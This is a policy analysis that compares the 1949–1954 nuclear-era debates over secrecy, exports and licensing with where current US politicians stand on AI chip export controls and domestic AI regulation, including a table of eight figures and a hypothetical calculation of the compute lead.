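### Why the hawks let industry and allies in

Four days after the hearings ended, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up the fallout over the Pacific, and the Air Force wanted to ask Britain to collect samples as the radioactive air drifted across the Atlantic. Hewlett and Duncan recount that Wilson hesitated because alerting the British might technically violate the Atomic Energy Act. He decided to call the British representative that evening anyway, but the law's strict limits on sharing had nearly kept the United States from getting evidence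 about a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet test also made secrecy seem less useful. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the AEC's main advisory committee, thought secrecy was hampering American and British scientists more than it slowed the Soviet Union. Many hawks took longer to reach that view, but by 1954 Cole and Hickenlooper were the main sponsors of a bill to let private companies run reactors and let the government share more with allies. Cole chaired the Joint Committee at the time and later became the first head of the IAEA.

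Cole and Hickenlooper had security reasons for wanting the government to loosen its hold on the nuclear industry. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and American officials worried about losing prestige and customers to them. NATO allies also needed some information about nuclear weapons to plan with the Americans. The strongest opposition came from Democrats who favoured public power and feared that a few companies would profit from research that taxpayers had funded. They held up the bill in the Senate for almost two weeks. Cole and Hickenlooper still kept licences for the companies they let into the industry.

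Strauss, who as a commissioner had voted against sending isotopes abroad, became chairman of the AEC in 1953. He then promoted reactor exports under Atoms for Peace and trusted American companies a great deal. While he was chairman, the AEC decided to rely on "prudent businessmen" to look after uranium, and gave the Fermi 1 reactor its conditional permit against expert advice. He supported the 1954 Act and its licences, so he did not oppose domestic control. But he enforced domestic rules lightly, which makes him a rather weak example for anyone who wants strict ones.

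Strauss did take personnel security seriously at home. In June 1954 the AEC under his leadership withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and had ridiculed Strauss's fears about isotopes at the 1949 hearings.

### Where eight present figures stand

Today's politicians are harder to classify because most votes on AI have been on large packages or on whether states may regulate. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 against broad federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Thom Tillis cast the only dissenting vote. Even Ted Cruz, the measure's chief advocate, ended up voting with Josh Hawley to remove it, so the vote is weak evidence of either senator's views.

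Bills and public statements are more informative. The table covers seven politicians and one presidential adviser. "Not established" means that a person's record on exports is not enough to determine their view of domestic oversight.

| Person | Exports to China | Rules for American AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Proposed a ban on AI exports | Testing before release, and liability for harm |
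| Mike Lawler, Republican representative | Sponsored a bill to control remote access | Government review before release |
| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | Sponsored stronger enforcement | A testing framework |
| Tom Cotton, Republican senator | Strict controls and chip tracking | Not established |
| Jim Banks, Republican senator | Sponsored priority for American chip buyers | Not established |
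| John Moolenaar, Republican representative | Opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 | Not established |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | Defended some chip sales, but worried about chipmaking tools | One national standard, with state laws preempted |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Opposed the AI Diffusion Rule; less clear on China | Light federal rules, with state laws preempted |

### Hawley, Lawler and Warner

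In September 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that called for both an independent body to license advanced AI models and export controls to keep AI models and hardware from China and Russia. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI exports to China and AI imports from it. Later that year he and Blumenthal proposed the Department of Energy tests.

Hawley's reasons differ from those of many people who want AI licences. On 30 September 2026 he called for companies to pay when their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause serious harm, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room. Crowell & Moring list a bill he wrote with the Democrat Chris Murphy to create such liability for hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He also rejected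 proposals that would let AI companies coordinate with one another or help to write their own rules. Hawley seems to distrust both large AI companies and China, so he feels less pressure than most hawks to choose between regulating the companies and competing with China.

Lawler is closer to a conventional security hawk. He introduced the House bill to extend export controls to remote access, telling Congress that China could otherwise "access our tech through the cloud", as the Associated Press reported. He also co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, which includes NSA reviews. Both bills treat AI as a national security problem, and the second applies to American companies.

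Warner could chair the Senate Intelligence Committee in the new Congress. In July 2026 he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Its system for reporting incidents would be voluntary. In August he and Jon Husted, a Republican, introduced four bills on export enforcement and Chinese AI. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that one would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring smuggling cases. Another would make BIS check whether blacklisted foreign companies' affiliates in the United States can obtain products that their parents cannot.

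Lawler's case shows that a politician can be tough on China and also favour rules at home. But these politicians would control chips at the border and models at home, whereas in the nuclear era Congress controlled the same uranium in both places. Mitt Romney, who left the Senate in January 2025, came closer to the nuclear approach with his 2024 bill, which covered both chips and models.

### Cotton, Banks and Moolenaar

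Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, is one of the strongest supporters of chip controls in Congress. He introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act in 2025. On 3 December 2026 he said he would pursue an inquiry into chip smuggling even if it implicated senior officials in the Trump administration, according to *Tom Cotton Vows to Pursue Trump-Era AI Chip Investigation* (Williams, 2026).

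Senator Tom Cotton treats American computing capacity as something to protect. He has asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres, saying that China wants to "kneecap our processing power" (Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). The allegation came from a think tank, and many Americans oppose data centres for other reasons, such as electricity prices. But his response suggests he might also see a domestic rule that slowed the building of clusters as a threat to that capacity.

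In a July letter, Cotton urged the government to ban its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, which might contain hidden backdoors. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that the letter also called for strict export controls and for the government to "actively nurture" open American models. So Cotton supports some domestic AI rules when the danger comes from China, which is similar to Hickenlooper's interest in Communist students and security clearances. None of the letter's proposals would make an American developer report its compute or test its models, but Cotton's support for data centres doesn't show that he opposes such a duty.

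Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act in the Senate. The bill would give American buyers priority for chips, which suggests that he wants plenty of compute at home and less in China. It does not show whether he would object to the government knowing who bought the chips.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected in July 2025 when the administration allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. He also introduced a bill to keep federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. Like Cotton, he has backed restrictions on Chinese AI inside the United States, but that does not show how he views rules for American AI.

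These three leave AI safety rules out of their proposals rather than opposing them. China hawks are often described as opponents of domestic regulation, and that may be true of some of the three, but their recorded positions don't establish it. A lobbyist for a chip register might persuade Cotton more easily by presenting it as part of his smuggling inquiry than by citing the risks of advanced AI.

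### Sacks, Cruz and the appeal of one federal rule

Sacks has been sceptical of both controls, with important exceptions. In 2025 he defended selling the H20 to China, arguing that a ban would push Chinese companies towards Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. But Dean Ball, who had helped draft the administration's AI plan, told a House subcommittee that Sacks has recognised the threat that Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment pose to America's long-term lead in AI chips (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*).

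At home, President Trump asked Sacks and another adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a national standard that would displace state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Yet Sacks publicly defended the June order that took Fable 5 off the market. He apparently dislikes standing rules for AI more than government intervention.

Cruz has led the Senate campaign against state AI laws. Two attempts in 2025 to attach preemption of those laws to larger bills failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). In September 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. He criticised the AI Diffusion Rule for making it harder to sell American AI abroad. Most of that rule's new limits fell on countries other than China, so his criticism does not show that he wants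 to sell China the best chips.

Nuclear history gives some support to hawks who, like Cruz, want a single national rule. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic drew on it in The National Interest, where they praised the 1954 Act's single federal regulator. They are right that the Act aimed for both centralisation and business growth. But that regulator could refuse a licence, so the Act is a good precedent for replacing state safety rules with a strong federal AI agency, and a poor one for removing them without a replacement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 moratorium on state laws was that "you can’t preempt something with nothing".

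### The case for controlling exports only

The argument for treating chip exports and domestic use differently is that chips shipped to China strengthen a rival, while chips used in Texas strengthen the United States. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, called compute "the lifeblood of the AI economy" in testimony in June 2026 and argued that export controls exist to preserve the American lead in it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes export controls as half of a strategy, restricting China's compute while industrial policy and foreign partnerships increase America's.

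Ball has called it "senseless" to deny compute to the domestic economy. In his 2025 testimony he supported tighter export limits on chipmaking equipment, but warned that Nvidia and AMD could lose the worldwide community of programmers who build on their products if chip exports were limited. He took a job at OpenAI in June 2026, according to Page (2026), *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that domestic rules would affect.

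A hypothetical example shows why hawks find the argument persuasive. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, a lead of 5 to 1. Export controls that cut China to 1.5 units raise the lead to 6.7 to 1. If domestic licensing then reduces US compute by a fifth, the lead falls to 5.3 to 1, and most of the gain from the export controls is lost.

There is also a practical reason to restrict exports more tightly than domestic use. If an American company misuses its chips, police can search its offices and a court can order it to stop. BIS has much less power over a buyer in Shenzhen once the chips have arrived. Nuclear export rules were stricter than domestic ones for much the same reason.

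These are good reasons for stricter export rules, but they do not rule out domestic rules, because how much compute is lost depends on the rule. If a reporting requirement for large clusters reduced US compute by a thousandth, the lead in the example would stay at almost exactly 6.7 to 1. Ball's word "deny" fits a refused licence or a cap on chips, but not a duty to tell the Commerce Department where a large cluster is, because the owner can still use every chip.

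The argument also assumes that chips sold domestically stay in the country, but Hao Global's did not. A record of large domestic purchases could therefore be worth a small burden, even to someone who cares only about China's share of compute.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European countries do. If they are right, domestic rules need no support from export controls. However, a hawk may still value a control that only slows China down.

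### Promoting an industry while licensing it

The nuclear programme is evidence against the claim that oversight at home means giving up national strength. The AEC subsidised and licensed private reactors at the same time. Cole and Hickenlooper supported growth and licensing in the same bill, at the height of the Cold War. They evidently thought American companies could help compete with the Soviet Union while under federal control.

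This reply rebuts the general claim that hawks must choose. It is a much weaker argument for licensing AI developers, because the nuclear licences of 1954 did not cover the part of the industry that mattered most to the arms race. The government made plutonium and bomb-grade uranium in its own plants, which needed no licence from the AEC. Hickenlooper, who complained in 1949 that the AEC was developing weapons too slowly, could therefore support licences for power companies in 1954 without delaying weapons production.

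AI has no such separation, because the companies that sell chatbots to the public also build the models that American intelligence agencies and armed forces want, often on the same clusters. If a regulator makes OpenAI or Anthropic wait for permission to train a model, it slows the companies that hawks are counting on to stay ahead of China. Congress could exempt models built for the military, but developers usually train one general model and then adapt it for different customers, so the exemption might cover most frontier training.

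A hawk could avoid much of this conflict by supporting only the domestic duties that protect the lead. Developers would have to guard their weights and report suspected espionage, and dealers would have to record large chip sales. Hickenlooper wanted roughly these kinds of controls in 1949, and they would fit Cotton's concerns today. They would not stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model of its own.
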